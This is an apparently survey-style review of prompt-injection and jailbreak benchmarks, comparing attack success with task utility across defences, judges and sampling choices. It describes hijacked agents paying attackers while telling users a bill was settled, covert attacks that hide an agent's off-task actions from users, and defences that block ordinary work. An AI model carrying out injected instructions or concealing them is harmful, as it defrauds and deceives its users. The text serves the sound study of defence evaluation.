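In *AutoDojo*, which uses AgentDojo's tasks, a run can count as useful even if the agent also completes the attacker's task. *AutoDojo* describes utility under attack simply as the rate of task completion while an injection is present. Undefended GPT-4o-mini completed the user's task in 165 of 389 cases and the attacker's in 228. Those add up to 393, so it completed both in at least 4 cases and possibly in as many as 165.

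The code examples in *AgentDojo* suggest that its own figures work the same way. The function that checks the user's task receives the agent's answer and the state of the accounts before and after the run, but not the attacker's goal, so it can detect a side effect only if the effect changes something it inspects. None of the ten models from 2024 has figures that add up to more than 100%, so the published results don't settle the matter. The cautious reading is that utility under attack measures only task completion and therefore puts no limit on harm. Publishing how many runs fell into each of the four combinations of outcomes would solve the problem.

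A second test by Zhang and colleagues shows that task completion can reveal little about a model's resistance to prompt injection. A user gives the model a document and asks three questions about it. The document also contains planted instructions to make a tool call that the user doesn't want. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite both answered all three questions correctly in 100% of cases, but the attack success rate was 0% for GPT-5.5 and 100% for Flash Lite.

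The two percentages probably have different denominators. The attack rates are all multiples of 1/56, and there were 56 pairings of task and attacker's goal. The utility rates are multiples of 1/392, and 392 is 56 pairings times seven wordings. Zhang and colleagues seem to have counted a pairing as hijacked if any of the seven wordings worked, but averaged utility over all seven. If so, Flash Lite obeyed at least one wording in every pairing and still answered every question correctly. The AgentDojo figures may be pooled in the same way, which would explain how Gemini 3.1 Pro's two rates can add up to 161%.

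### Paying for resistance with lost tasks

Attack success alone is a poor basis for choosing a defence, because an agent that does less is harder to misuse. *AgentDojo* tested several defences on GPT-4o.

| Defence | Utility under attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 47.7% |
| Repeat the user's request after every tool call | 67.3% | 27.8% |
| Restrict the agent to tools it picked before reading outside material | 56.3% | 7.5% |
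| Stop the agent if a detector suspects an injection | 21.1% | 8% |

Attacks succeed almost equally often against the detector and the tool restriction, but the agent completes more than twice as many tasks with the tool restriction. Of the three defenses, repeating the request lets the agent complete the most tasks, but attacks also succeed most often against it. The tool restriction works well partly because many of the benchmark's user tasks only require reading, while the attacker's goals require sending or changing something. In 17% of cases, the tools needed for the user's task are also enough to carry out the attack.

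Detectors can make an agent less useful even when nobody is attacking. PIGuard, which deletes sentences that look like injected instructions, lowered DeepSeek-v4-Pro's benign utility by 35.1 points. The loss depends heavily on the type of task. *AutoDojo* tested PIGuard on the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash and found that the number of travel tasks completed fell from 16 of 20 to 1 of 20. All 16 banking tasks remained achievable, so a test on banking tasks alone would not have shown the loss.

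*AutoDojo* tested ten defences on GPT-4o-mini, including DataFilter, CaMeL and ROPE. DataFilter is a language model that removes injected instructions from whatever the agent reads. CaMeL has one model write a program from the user's request alone, while another model, which can't use tools, reads the untrusted material. ROPE blocks an action if a sensitive detail, such as an account number, came from an untrusted source. In the adaptive attack, a language model repeatedly rewrites the injection based on how often earlier versions worked.

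| Defence | Benign utility | Utility under fixed attack | Fixed attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.7% | 42.4% | 58.6% | 52.4% |
| PIGuard | 43.9% | 30.6% | 0.0% | 28.0% |
| DataFilter | 64.9% | 53.2% | 12.6% | 33.4% |
| CaMeL | 26.3% | 24.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| ROPE | 59.6% | 45.5% | 6.4% | 4.4% |

Under the fixed attack, the ten defences' rankings by utility under attack and by resistance have a correlation of −0.4, so defences that block more attacks tend to leave agents less useful. Under the adaptive attack, the correlation is about zero, because filters such as PIGuard lose much of their apparent protection without regaining their lost utility. In one adaptive case, the attacker's text looked like an ordinary bill and had no sentence that read as an instruction. PIGuard let it through, and the agent paid the attacker and told the user the bill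 was settled.

Of the four defenses, ROPE best balances stopping attacks with letting the agent complete its tasks, although ROPE and *AutoDojo* share some researchers. CaMeL stopped every attack on this model, but the agent could complete only about a quarter of its tasks with it.

A defense can also make an agent much less useful and still let attacks through. *AutoDojo* repeated the tests on AgentDyn, a benchmark with more open-ended tasks. Without an attack, GPT-4o-mini completed 28 of 60 tasks when undefended, but only 1 with a filter called ProtectAI. The adaptive attack still succeeded in 19.1% of cases with the filter.

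Prompt injection is harder to stop when users ask agents to follow instructions found in outside material, such as an online to-do list. A filter then has no clear way to tell the attacker's instructions from those on the list. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, adaptive attacks succeeded in 54.2% of such cases in AgentDojo (only 24 cases), compared with 17.3% when the user had specified everything. Defences that restrict the agent's actions did better, but on many of these tasks they allow it only to read, which can also stop it from doing what the user asked.

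*CTO* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2026), a report from the security company Alias Robotics on a small model for cybersecurity work, shows the same trade-off on a smaller scale. On AgentDojo tasks, adding a guard to the model reduced successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also reduced the number of tasks completed when there was no attack from 23 to 13 out of 32.

Whether the guard is worth using depends on how often attacks happen. If 1 task in 100 contains an injection, then for every 100 tasks the guard prevents about 0.19 hijackings and causes about 31 tasks to fail. It is worth using only if a hijacking is at least 165 times as bad as a failed task, and counting the tasks it spoils during attacks would raise that threshold. A stolen bank balance may be that bad, but an unwanted calendar entry probably isn't. If half of all tasks contained an injection, the threshold would fall to about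 1.7.

The guard's trade-off was worse in another of the company's tests, where it reduced the number of tool calls injections provoked only from 29 to 26 of 165, while completed tasks fell from 136 to 118. Without a guard, a larger model from the same company did better than the small one on both AgentDojo scores, with 7 successful attacks in 64 and 29 completed tasks in 32.

Some defences lower attack success and raise utility, at least for some models. Zhang and colleagues converted all untrusted text into images before the agent read it, because models are less likely to follow instructions in an image. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, attack success fell from 83.1% to 41.5% and utility under attack rose from 77.7% to 87.4%. For Grok 4.3, the same change lowered attack success by only 8.5 points and reduced utility by 14.4 points. Developers therefore have to measure both scores on the model they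 plan to use.

### Attacks the user doesn't notice

To study attacks that users wouldn't notice, Lee and colleagues classified successful attacks as overt or covert. An attack is overt if the agent's final reply shows that it did something the user hadn't asked for, and covert if the reply gives no sign of this. They used GPT-4o to classify the replies and compared a sample of its labels with those from people and a second model.

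On LLaMA-3.3-70B, a new attack designed to stay hidden succeeded about as often as an older one but left the agent much more useful.

| Attack on LLaMA-3.3-70B | Attack success | Covert success | Utility under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older attack (ChatInject) | 32.1% | 2.6% | 24.7% |
| Covert attack (ICoA) | 32.5% | 23.8% | 36.0% |

Utility was 11.4 points higher under the covert attack than under the older one, though still below the 50.5% of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking. The covert attack looks milder by this measure, but the user would have had no warning in about three quarters of its successes, compared with 8% of the older attack's.

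On Gemini-2.5-Flash, the covert attack succeeded more often than AgentDojo's standard attack (47.8% compared with 41.8%), and the agent also completed more of the user's tasks (45.6% compared with 39.7%). On Qwen3-235B and GPT-4o-mini, the covert attack also succeeded more often, but the agents completed fewer user tasks. Lee and colleagues found that higher attack success usually comes with lower utility, because carrying out the attacker's task tends to interfere with the user's.

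Lee and colleagues examined 2,087 successful hijackings by older attacks. In 67.7% of the covert hijackings, the agent returned to the user's task after finishing the attacker's, while in 70.9% of the overt ones, it stopped after the attacker's task and reported what it had done. A hijacked agent's good performance on the user's task can therefore be a sign that the user is less likely to discover the hijacking.

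Overall attack success also does not reflect this difference. On Qwen3-235B, a defence that told the agent to ignore instructions in tool output left the covert attack's overall success almost unchanged, at 56.9% compared with 55.4%. But covert success fell from 36.0% to 21.0%, so users had a better chance of noticing the damage. These tests all ended with the agent's first reply, and a user might discover the attack later in a longer conversation.

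### Rankings of search results

Language models also rank search results, and a website's owner can plant text in a page to persuade the model to rank it first. *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks* (Yin, Wang et al., 2026) measures how often this works and how it affects ranking quality. Attack success is the share of trials in which the model switched its first choice to the page with the planted text. The metric for ranking quality is nDCG@10, which is 1 if the top ten results are in the best possible order and lower if relevant pages are missing or ranked too low.

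Attacks succeeded more often on DBpedia, a collection of short encyclopedia entries, but ranking quality fell much further on TREC-DL 2019, a set of web searches. So which dataset looks more vulnerable depends on the measure, but this doesn't show that the two measures would rank models differently.

The two measures mostly agree across models. Yin and colleagues published detailed figures on TREC-DL 2019 for eight models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. The correlation between attack success and loss of ranking quality is 0.95 when attack success is averaged over the four attack variants in the format the study used for full rankings. Two Flan-T5 models had attack success of about 4% and lost no quality, while Qwen3-32B had attack success of 93% and its ranking quality fell from 0.72 to 0.24.

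Performance agrees less with resistance to the attack if it is measured by the quality that remains under attack instead of the quality lost. The correlation is then 0.52, mainly because of Gemma-3-1B. Attacks on this model succeeded only 4% of the time, but its ranking quality was 0.23 even without an attack, less than half that of a simple keyword search. Like Command-R+, it resists attacks mostly because it does the task poorly. Without Gemma-3-1B, the correlation is 0.89.

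Close agreement makes sense because moving an irrelevant page to the top directly lowers the list's quality. But an attack can also succeed without harming the user, since the model may swap one irrelevant page for another. In the quality tests, Yin and colleagues also planted text in every irrelevant page the model had to rank, which they acknowledge is more than a real attacker could usually do. An owner who promotes a single page might gain a lot of visitors while barely changing the average quality of the results.

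## Experiments on chatbots: jailbreaks and accuracy on difficult prompts

Chatbot testers usually measure worst-case performance and targeted harm elicitation with different prompts and models, so anyone who wants to compare the rankings has to assemble them from separate studies.

### The worst wording of a harmless request

Cao, Cai and colleagues (2024) measured how much worse a model's answers get when a user happens to word a request badly, in *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models*. They took everyday requests from an existing benchmark and had GPT-4 write ten paraphrases of each. People then checked and corrected the paraphrases to make every version fluent and keep the original meaning.

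GPT-4 Turbo compared each answer with its own and estimated the chance that the tested model's answer was better, so a score of 50 means the two are equally good. With s(x_ij) for the score on wording j of request i,

$$\text{worst-prompt performance}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{j=1,\dots,11}\ s(x_{ij})$$

This measure, like robust accuracy, takes the worst result on each input and then averages over inputs. Any natural rewording of the input is allowed, but the search covers only eleven of them, and nobody is trying to make the model fail.

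| Model | Average wording | Worst wording | Best wording | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 31.0 | 8.7 | 62.4 | 19.1 |
| Llama 2 70B | 29.2 | 9.4 | 54.9 | 15.6 |
| Llama 2 13B | 24.0 | 4.8 | 52.1 | 16.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 21.8 | 4.2 | 45.3 | 14.6 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 20.0 | 5.4 | 39.9 | 12.9 |
| Llama 2 7B | 19.5 | 5.4 | 43.5 | 13.3 |
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 15.3 | 4.4 | 36.6 | 11.8 |

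Every model scores far lower on its worst wordings than on average. Llama 2 70B, one of the two best models, scores lower on its worst wordings than the weakest model does on average. Some of the gap between worst and average scores would appear even if wording made no difference, because the lowest of eleven noisy scores is below their average. The worst score also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. For Llama 2 70B, it averages 21.0 with two wordings, 14.0 with five and 9.4 with eleven.

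When models are ranked by their performance on the worst wording instead of their average across wordings, Mistral 7B falls from fourth to last and GPT-3.5 Turbo rises from fifth to third. The two rankings have a correlation of 0.57. Cao and colleagues also use the standard deviation as a measure of robustness. Gemma 2B, which leads neither ranking, has the smallest standard deviation, but mainly because its answers are poor however the user words the request.

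Different models struggle with different wordings of a request, so a tester can't reuse one list of difficult wordings for all of them. The seven models had almost no worst wordings in common, and even the three sizes of Llama 2 shared only 2%. The models were also poor at identifying their own bad wordings. When shown its best and worst wording of a request, Llama 2 70B picked the better one 59% of the time, and the smaller Llama models did no better than chance.

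Combining a model's predictions across all eleven wordings did raise the worst-case score. With this method, Llama 2 70B scored 31.4 whichever wording the user started from, slightly above its usual average. However, the method multiplied the computation required, and Llama 2 13B scored 17.3, well below its usual average of 24.0.

### Consistency on easy questions

Current models still have this problem, though in a milder form. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. In a stricter test, a model answers each question four times and passes a family only if all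 16 answers are correct. The same five models passed 85.8% of families on average.

*Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) gives the strict scores of individual models. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored highest, at 92.4%. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 80.5%, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%, and the weakest model scored 18.6%.

Astra answered 97.8% of questions correctly on a single try. If its mistakes fell at random, it would pass only about 70% of families (0.978¹⁶). Its actual score is much higher, so its mistakes must be concentrated in a few families. This is good for most users, but anyone who knows which families those are can provoke an error fairly reliably.

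The strict test is hard for people too. According to Faisal, human raters got 90.8% of the original questions right on one attempt. Someone with that accuracy who made mistakes at random would pass about 21% of families.

Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five earlier models (two Gemini, two Claude and one GPT) had got it wrong, so the scores don't show how often models fail on everyday questions. This selection may also put newer Gemini and Claude models at a slight disadvantage, since Cao and colleagues found that models from the same family are more likely to struggle with the same prompts.

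### A fixed list of harms

*HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) tests models against jailbreaks using a list of 510 harmful behaviours. The list was guided by the usage policies of four AI companies and covers seven areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, misinformation and harassment. It excludes requests that many people might make for harmless reasons, such as writing encryption code.

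A hundred of the behaviours come with specific background material, such as a profile of the person a misleading email is meant to persuade. One of the researchers spent ten minutes on each of 20 such tasks and could complete none of them using Google, but could complete about half of the tasks from two older lists. Without any jailbreak, models complied with 46% of the requests that included background material on average, compared with 24% of the standard ones.

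Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attack methods on 33 models and defences. Each attack generates prompts for a behaviour on the list, and an automated classifier checks whether the response exhibits that behaviour. Every model was vulnerable to at least one attack, but none of the attacks worked on all the models.

Size made little difference within a family of models. Averaged over 16 attacks on text models, the success rate was 8.4% for Llama 2 7B, 8.4% for the 13B version and 10.4% for the 70B version. Training mattered much more. Vicuna 7B starts from the same pretrained network as Llama 2 7B, but its developers trained it further on conversations with other chatbots instead of putting it through Llama 2's safety training. Attacks on Vicuna 7B succeeded 42.8% of the time, about five times as often as on Llama 2 7B.

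The choice of attack can also reverse which of two models ranks as more robust. Mazeika and colleagues trained a model called R2D2 to resist GCG, an attack that adds an optimised string of text to a request. GCG succeeded in 5.5% of cases on R2D2 and 37.5% on Llama 2 70B. Under TAP, in which another language model keeps rewriting the request, the rates were 60.8% for R2D2 and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Like the reinforcement-learning agents trained against one attacker, R2D2 gained much less protection against attacks unlike the one it had trained on.

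Models also differ in which harms are easiest to elicit. For the Llama 2 and GPT models, misinformation had the highest success rate (excluding copyright), while for Baichuan 2 and Starling it was chemical and biological weapons and drugs.

### Ten kinds of harm in three Claude models

*Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested this on much stronger models with a longer list of 7,826 harmful requests in ten categories. The study began with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5, and a later revision added Fable 5.1. An attack counted as successful only if at least four of five judge models, each from a different company, rated the response harmful.

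| Attack | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree search (TAP): rewrites the request repeatedly and keeps the most promising versions | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Persuasion (PAP): rewrites the request once to make it sound justified | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Fixed disguises, such as codes and role-play | 0.2% | 0.04% | not tested |

The study ran a fourth attack, PAIR, on different parts of the list for different models, so its rates aren't comparable across models. The next table combines the results for tree search and persuasion, which the study ran on the same requests for all three models. The table's rates come from the study's counts of successful attacks.

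| Category of harm | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, insults and hate | 5.5% | 4.4% | 12.6% |
| Privacy | 3.0% | 0.6% | 1.1% |
| Physical safety | 4.2% | 2.1% | 8.1% |
| Crime and fraud | 8.2% | 1.7% | 13.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 9.2% | 0.3% | 1.2% |
| Information and politics | 3.5% | 3.8% | 7.2% |
| Sexual, violent or offensive content | 5.5% | 3.0% | 9.5% |
| Intellectual property | 2.1% | 0.5% | 5.1% |
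| Harmful advice and manipulation | 3.8% | 3.3% | 9.5% |
| Child safety | 10.8% | 5.2% | 5.0% |
| All requests | 5.8% | 2.7% | 8.2% |

Fable 5 had the fewest successful attacks in eight of the ten categories, though Franco reports nine. On information and politics, 41 attacks succeeded against Fable 5 and 37 against Opus 4.8. On child safety, 77 succeeded against Fable 5 and 75 against Fable 5.1. Both differences are small enough to be chance, so the case for Fable 5 as the safest of the three models is strong across these ten categories. It is weaker within narrower categories. On misinformation, 21.7% of attacks against Fable 5 succeeded, the highest rate of the three.

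The ranking of the other two models depends heavily on the harm. Attacks succeeded more often against Fable 5.1 overall and in seven categories, but cybersecurity attacks succeeded about eight times as often against Opus 4.8 as against Fable 5.1. A company worried only about privacy, cybersecurity and child safety would find a combined success rate of 8.2% for Opus 4.8 and 2.6% for Fable 5.1, the reverse of their overall order. Two testers using targeted harm elicitation with the same attacks and judges could therefore recommend different models because they named different harms.

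The comparison with Fable 5.1 has a flaw, because a newer language model attacked it. If the newer attacker is stronger, Fable 5.1 would look less robust than it is. A stronger attacker could not easily explain why Fable 5.1 did better than Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, so that reversal probably reflects a real difference between the models.

Fable 5's lead also depends partly on how often it gave no answer. It responded to 56.1% of the attack prompts, compared with 91.0% for Opus 4.8 and 76.4% for Fable 5.1. Among prompts that got a response, tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models (9.7% on Fable 5, 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 12.1% on Fable 5.1). Persuasion rates still differed widely, at 0.7% on Fable 5, 3.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.5% on Fable 5.1.

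Franco concludes that much of Fable 5's apparent robustness to tree search comes from a tendency not to engage. But an empty response is as useless to an attacker as a refusal, so the unadjusted rates are the right measure of how often attacks elicited harmful responses. The adjusted rates also compare the three models on different sets of prompts, because the models didn't all respond to the same ones. The study didn't measure how often Fable 5 also fails to answer harmless requests.

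### How useful a jailbroken answer is

HarmBench counts a response as harmful if the model clearly tried to do what the attacker asked, even if, for example, the malicious code it wrote doesn't work. Scoring attempts separates a model's safety training from its ability, so it avoids the problem with weak agents, which looked safe because they couldn't carry out the attacker's task. But it doesn't show whether the attacker got anything useful.

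Nikolić and colleagues (2025) measured this in *The Jailbreak Tax*. Instructions for a real weapon are hard to grade, so they made models refuse harmless questions with known answers, such as maths problems. They then jailbroke the models and marked the answers. With A₀ for the model's accuracy when it answers normally and A_J for its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak, the tax is

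$$T=\frac{A_0-A_J}{A_0}$$

They tried eight jailbreaks on five sets of questions. All eight got past the refusals on maths, but accuracy fell by up to 92%.

The tax connects the two scores. If S is the share of requests that a jailbreak gets the model to answer, the share that it gets the model to answer *correctly* is

$$S\times A_0\,(1-T)$$

S measures targeted harm elicitation, and A₀(1 − T) measures performance under attack. Suppose a model is normally 90% accurate (A₀ = 0.9). A jailbreak that works on 90% of requests (S = 0.9) with a tax of 80% (T = 0.8) gets correct answers to about 16% of requests. A jailbreak that works on 40% of requests with a tax of 5% gets correct answers to about 34%. The second jailbreak's success rate is less than half the first's, but it gives the attacker about twice as many correct answers.

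The formula also treats good performance as a source of risk, because accuracy on strange prompts helps both ordinary users and attackers who have got past a model's refusals. If two models comply with the same share of harmful requests, the one that is more accurate on strange prompts is probably more dangerous. Developers who improve worst-prompt performance without improving refusals could therefore increase the harm from a successful jailbreak.

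Maths is an imperfect substitute for harmful tasks because a single mistake makes an answer wrong, while a fraudulent email can contain several mistakes and still fool someone. Jailbreaks may therefore reduce a model's performance much less on that kind of task.

### General ability and jailbreak resistance

If more capable models were better at everything, including refusing harmful requests, the two scores would tend to rank models alike. In *Safetywashing*, Ren and colleagues (2024) examined this by combining standard tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score and correlating it with many safety benchmarks across dozens of models. Many of the benchmarks tracked capability closely, so developers could present ordinary gains in capability as progress on safety. Resistance to jailbreaks was much less correlated with capability.

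This agrees with HarmBench, which found no effect of model size, but the result depends on what counts as success. HarmBench counts an attempt as a success for every type of request except copyrighted text, which the model must actually reproduce. The table compares three sizes of the Qwen model on direct requests, with no jailbreak.

| Model | Complied with standard harmful requests | Reproduced copyrighted text |
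|---|---|---|
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 4% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 10% |
| Qwen 72B | 8.5% | 26% |

The largest model attempts harmful tasks about as often as the smallest, but it reproduces copyrighted text more than six times as often. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that small models can't reproduce the text. A score based on attempts can therefore stay level even though more capable models can do more harm.

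Ability is more clearly linked to worst-prompt performance. The larger Gemma model scores about twice as high on its worst prompt as the smaller one, and Llama 2 70B has the highest worst-prompt score of all seven models. But Llama 2 13B scores slightly lower on its worst prompt than the 7B version, even though it does better on average.

### Five models with both scores

Five of the seven models that Cao and colleagues tested also appear in HarmBench. The last column below shows the average success rate of the eight attacks that were run on all five.

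| Model | Score on worst wording | Average jailbreak success |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 9.38 | 9.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.44 | 30.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.42 | 6.6% |
| Llama 2 13B | 4.83 | 8.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.22 | 52.3% |

The rankings by worst-prompt performance and by jailbreak resistance have a correlation of 0.2 and disagree on the order of four of the ten pairs of models. The clearest reversal is between GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 13B. GPT-3.5 Turbo has better worst-prompt performance, but attacks on it succeeded almost four times as often.

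These figures are too sensitive to small changes to establish how closely the scores agree in general. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B differ by only 0.02 points on their worst wordings, and swapping them would raise the correlation to 0.5. The two studies may also have used different versions of Mistral 7B, and leaving it out lowers the correlation to −0.6. But the table shows that a model can perform relatively well on awkward wordings and still be easy to jailbreak.

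The published scores for current models can't be compared even this roughly. Faisal gives a consistency score for only one Claude model, Fable 5.2, while Franco tested Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. An earlier version's results can't stand in for a later version's, since persuasion succeeded 18 times as often on Fable 5.1 as on Fable 5. A comparison would also have to allow for the different skills involved, because visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, while Franco's attacks use only text.

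## How measurement choices change attack success rates

If two scores rank systems in opposite orders, the systems may have different strengths, or the testers may have counted success differently. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, give two conditions for a meaningful comparison of attack success rates. The rates must estimate comparable quantities, and each must estimate its quantity accurately. Comparing two-year survival on a new drug with three-year survival on an old one fails the first condition, even if both figures are accurate. Comparisons of jailbreaks often have the same problem, usually because the number of attempts differs.

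### Counting attempts

The name "attack success rate" suggests the share of attacks that work. For jailbreaks, it is usually the share of harmful *requests* that the attacker gets the model to fulfil, so it rises with the number of tries. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt independently has a 2% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 100 attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%. A paper could truthfully report either 2% or 87% as the success rate for the same attack on the same model.

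Chouldechova and colleagues found that a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B used different numbers of answers per request. Generation Exploitation, with a reported success rate of 89%, collected 392 answers and submitted the most promising one to the judge. GCG, with a rate of 31%, got a single answer. If each answer has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 will succeed 98% of the time, so the two rates don't show which attack is better. When Chouldechova and colleagues asked Llama 2 7B each unchanged request 50 times, with a setting that makes answers very random, they succeeded on 83% of requests. An earlier study had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on the same model, though with a different judge.

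The average success rate per attempt doesn't determine the result of repeated attempts, because some requests are more likely to succeed than others. Suppose a tester sends the same 100 requests to two systems.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| How it fails | 2% chance on every request | Always on 10 requests, never on the other 90 |
| Failures with one attempt per request | 2% | 10% |
| Failures with 100 attempts per request | 87% | 10% |

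System A looks safer after one attempt and far less safe after 100. This reversal can also create a false conflict between the two scores. Suppose the table describes both the harmless questions each system gets wrong and the harmful requests it complies with, so that each system fails in the same way on both. A tester who asked each question once but made 100 attempts at each harmful request would wrongly conclude that A is better at its task and B at resisting attackers.

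Real systems fall between these extremes. According to Anthropic figures reported by the news site VentureBeat, prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 had a success rate of 17.8% after one attempt and 78.6% after 200 when the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the rate would have passed 98% by the 20th attempt.

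Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, model this variation between requests. They find that the share of requests still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^−α, where α depends on how many requests have a success chance near zero. With ASR@N for the success rate after N attempts, a tester who has made n attempts per request can then predict the result of a larger number:

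$$\mathrm{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

This formula used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.7 percentage points. Estimating each request's chance of success separately and then applying the formula for independent attempts gave an average error of 12 points.

The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of attempts. Against GPT-4.1-mini, randomly altering letters in the request worked less often on the first try than ADV-LLM, an attack that adds text written by a specially trained model. The random changes had overtaken ADV-LLM by the 15th attempt, and after 1,000 attempts they had succeeded on 92.6% of requests, compared with 75.2% for ADV-LLM.

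Testers can also count an attack as successful only if every attempt works, as *The Great Pretender* (2026) does to measure how reliable an attack is. If each of five independent attempts has a 50% chance of working, the success rate is 97% when one success is enough and 3% when all five must work. The 97% figure is the relevant one for an attacker who can keep trying.

### Requests that aren't harmful

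A high success rate may mean only that the model answered reasonable questions. Chouldechova and colleagues examined 160 requests that were supposed to violate AI companies' usage policies. One asked for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten requests about political activities, they judged that answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might, and answering two would not. Several asked only whether the model *could* do something forbidden. The study that used the set had reported jailbreak success rates above 80% on the political requests for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and presented this as a failure to enforce OpenAI's policy.

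Harmless requests in a test set meant to contain only harmful ones can reverse a safety ranking. Suppose 40 of 100 requests are harmless. Model A answers all 40 of these and 6 of the 60 harmful ones, for a reported attack success rate of 46%. Model B answers 20 of the harmless requests and 18 of the harmful ones, for a rate of 38%. B ranks as safer even though it complies with 30% of the harmful requests, compared with 10% for A. A is also more useful, because it refuses none of the harmless ones.

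Chouldechova and colleagues raise a related problem with comparing categories of harm. If the fraud requests happen to be easier to get a model to answer than the weapons requests, a higher attack success rate for fraud may reflect the choice of requests. Researchers can still compare two models on the same fraud requests.

### Judges that make uneven mistakes

Let h be the true share of harmful answers, t the share of harmful answers that the judge catches, and f the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. The expected success rate for single attempts is

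$$\text{reported rate}=t\,h+f\,(1-h)$$

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which a judge is 80% accurate on two equally vulnerable systems but makes different kinds of mistakes on each. The error rates below produce their result.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers the judge catches (t) | 76% | 90% |
| Harmless answers the judge flags (f) | 16% | 30% |
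| Reported success rate | 46% | 60% |

With these error rates, A could look safer than B even if its true success rate were up to 23 percentage points higher. Using the same judge for every system therefore doesn't make a comparison fair.

Changing the judge has reversed which of two models appeared more vulnerable to an attack. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results by Andriushchenko and colleagues for one attack on two Claude models. With a rule-based judge, the attack succeeded on 24% of requests for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With a judge based on ChatGPT, the rates were 64% and 36%.

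*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) compared four judges on 596 answers that people had already labelled. One was HarmBench's classifier, which was trained for this job. The other three were small general-purpose language models that Gao instructed to act as judges. The last column is calculated from Gao's figures.

| Judge | Harmful answers caught | Flagged answers that were harmful | Resulting success rate |
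|---|---|---|---|
| People (majority of three) | – | – | 45% |
| HarmBench classifier | 97.4% | 83.5% | 53% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 64.8% | 81.0% | 36% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17.4% | 94.0% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 5.9% | 88.9% | 3% |

Gao didn't tune the instructions and tested no leading commercial model, so better judges of this type probably exist. Adding one sentence of refusal before a harmful answer changed the small models' verdict to "harmless" in 39% to 88% of cases. This could easily bias a comparison, because a chatbot that apologises and then complies would look safer than one that simply complies. The HarmBench classifier changed its verdict in only 0.4% of cases, although an attack designed with access to its internals fooled it on 21 of 30 answers.

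Gao recommends multiplying the reported rate by the share of flagged answers that were harmful. This works for the HarmBench classifier on Gao's own data, where it gives 44%, but it can fail badly on a safer model. The classifier flagged 16% of the harmless answers. With the same error rates and a true success rate of 5%, it would report 20%, and Gao's correction would reduce that only to 17%. Solving the equation above for h avoids the problem:

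$$h=\frac{\text{reported rate}-f}{t-f}$$

Testers still need to measure t and f separately for each system and attack, because both can vary.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports much lower judge accuracy, averaging close to 50% on attacked models. However, people labelled only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This excluded nearly all the obvious refusals, so the result describes accuracy on difficult cases. Errors on these cases can still change how attacks rank. In one comparison, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction for false alarms.

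Using a panel of judges only partly protects against judging errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* found that judges often agree on the wrong verdict. Requiring four of five judges to agree, as in the test of three Claude models on ten kinds of harm, therefore doesn't rule out shared mistakes.

### When the ranking of attacks collapses

In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) show how much measurement choices can change attack success rates. They ran eight attacks on three models with 50 harmful requests and scored the results in three ways. The first, a refusal-word check, counted any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second used a trained classifier, and the third used the language model Qwen3-30B to judge how specific and convincing each answer was.

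One attack translated requests into languages rare in training data. It had the highest success rate of the eight attacks under the refusal-word check, at 96.0%, and the lowest under the Qwen3 judge, at 2.7%. Nguyen and colleagues read 50 answers from one model, Vicuna, and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English, which gave the attacker nothing useful but contained no refusal.

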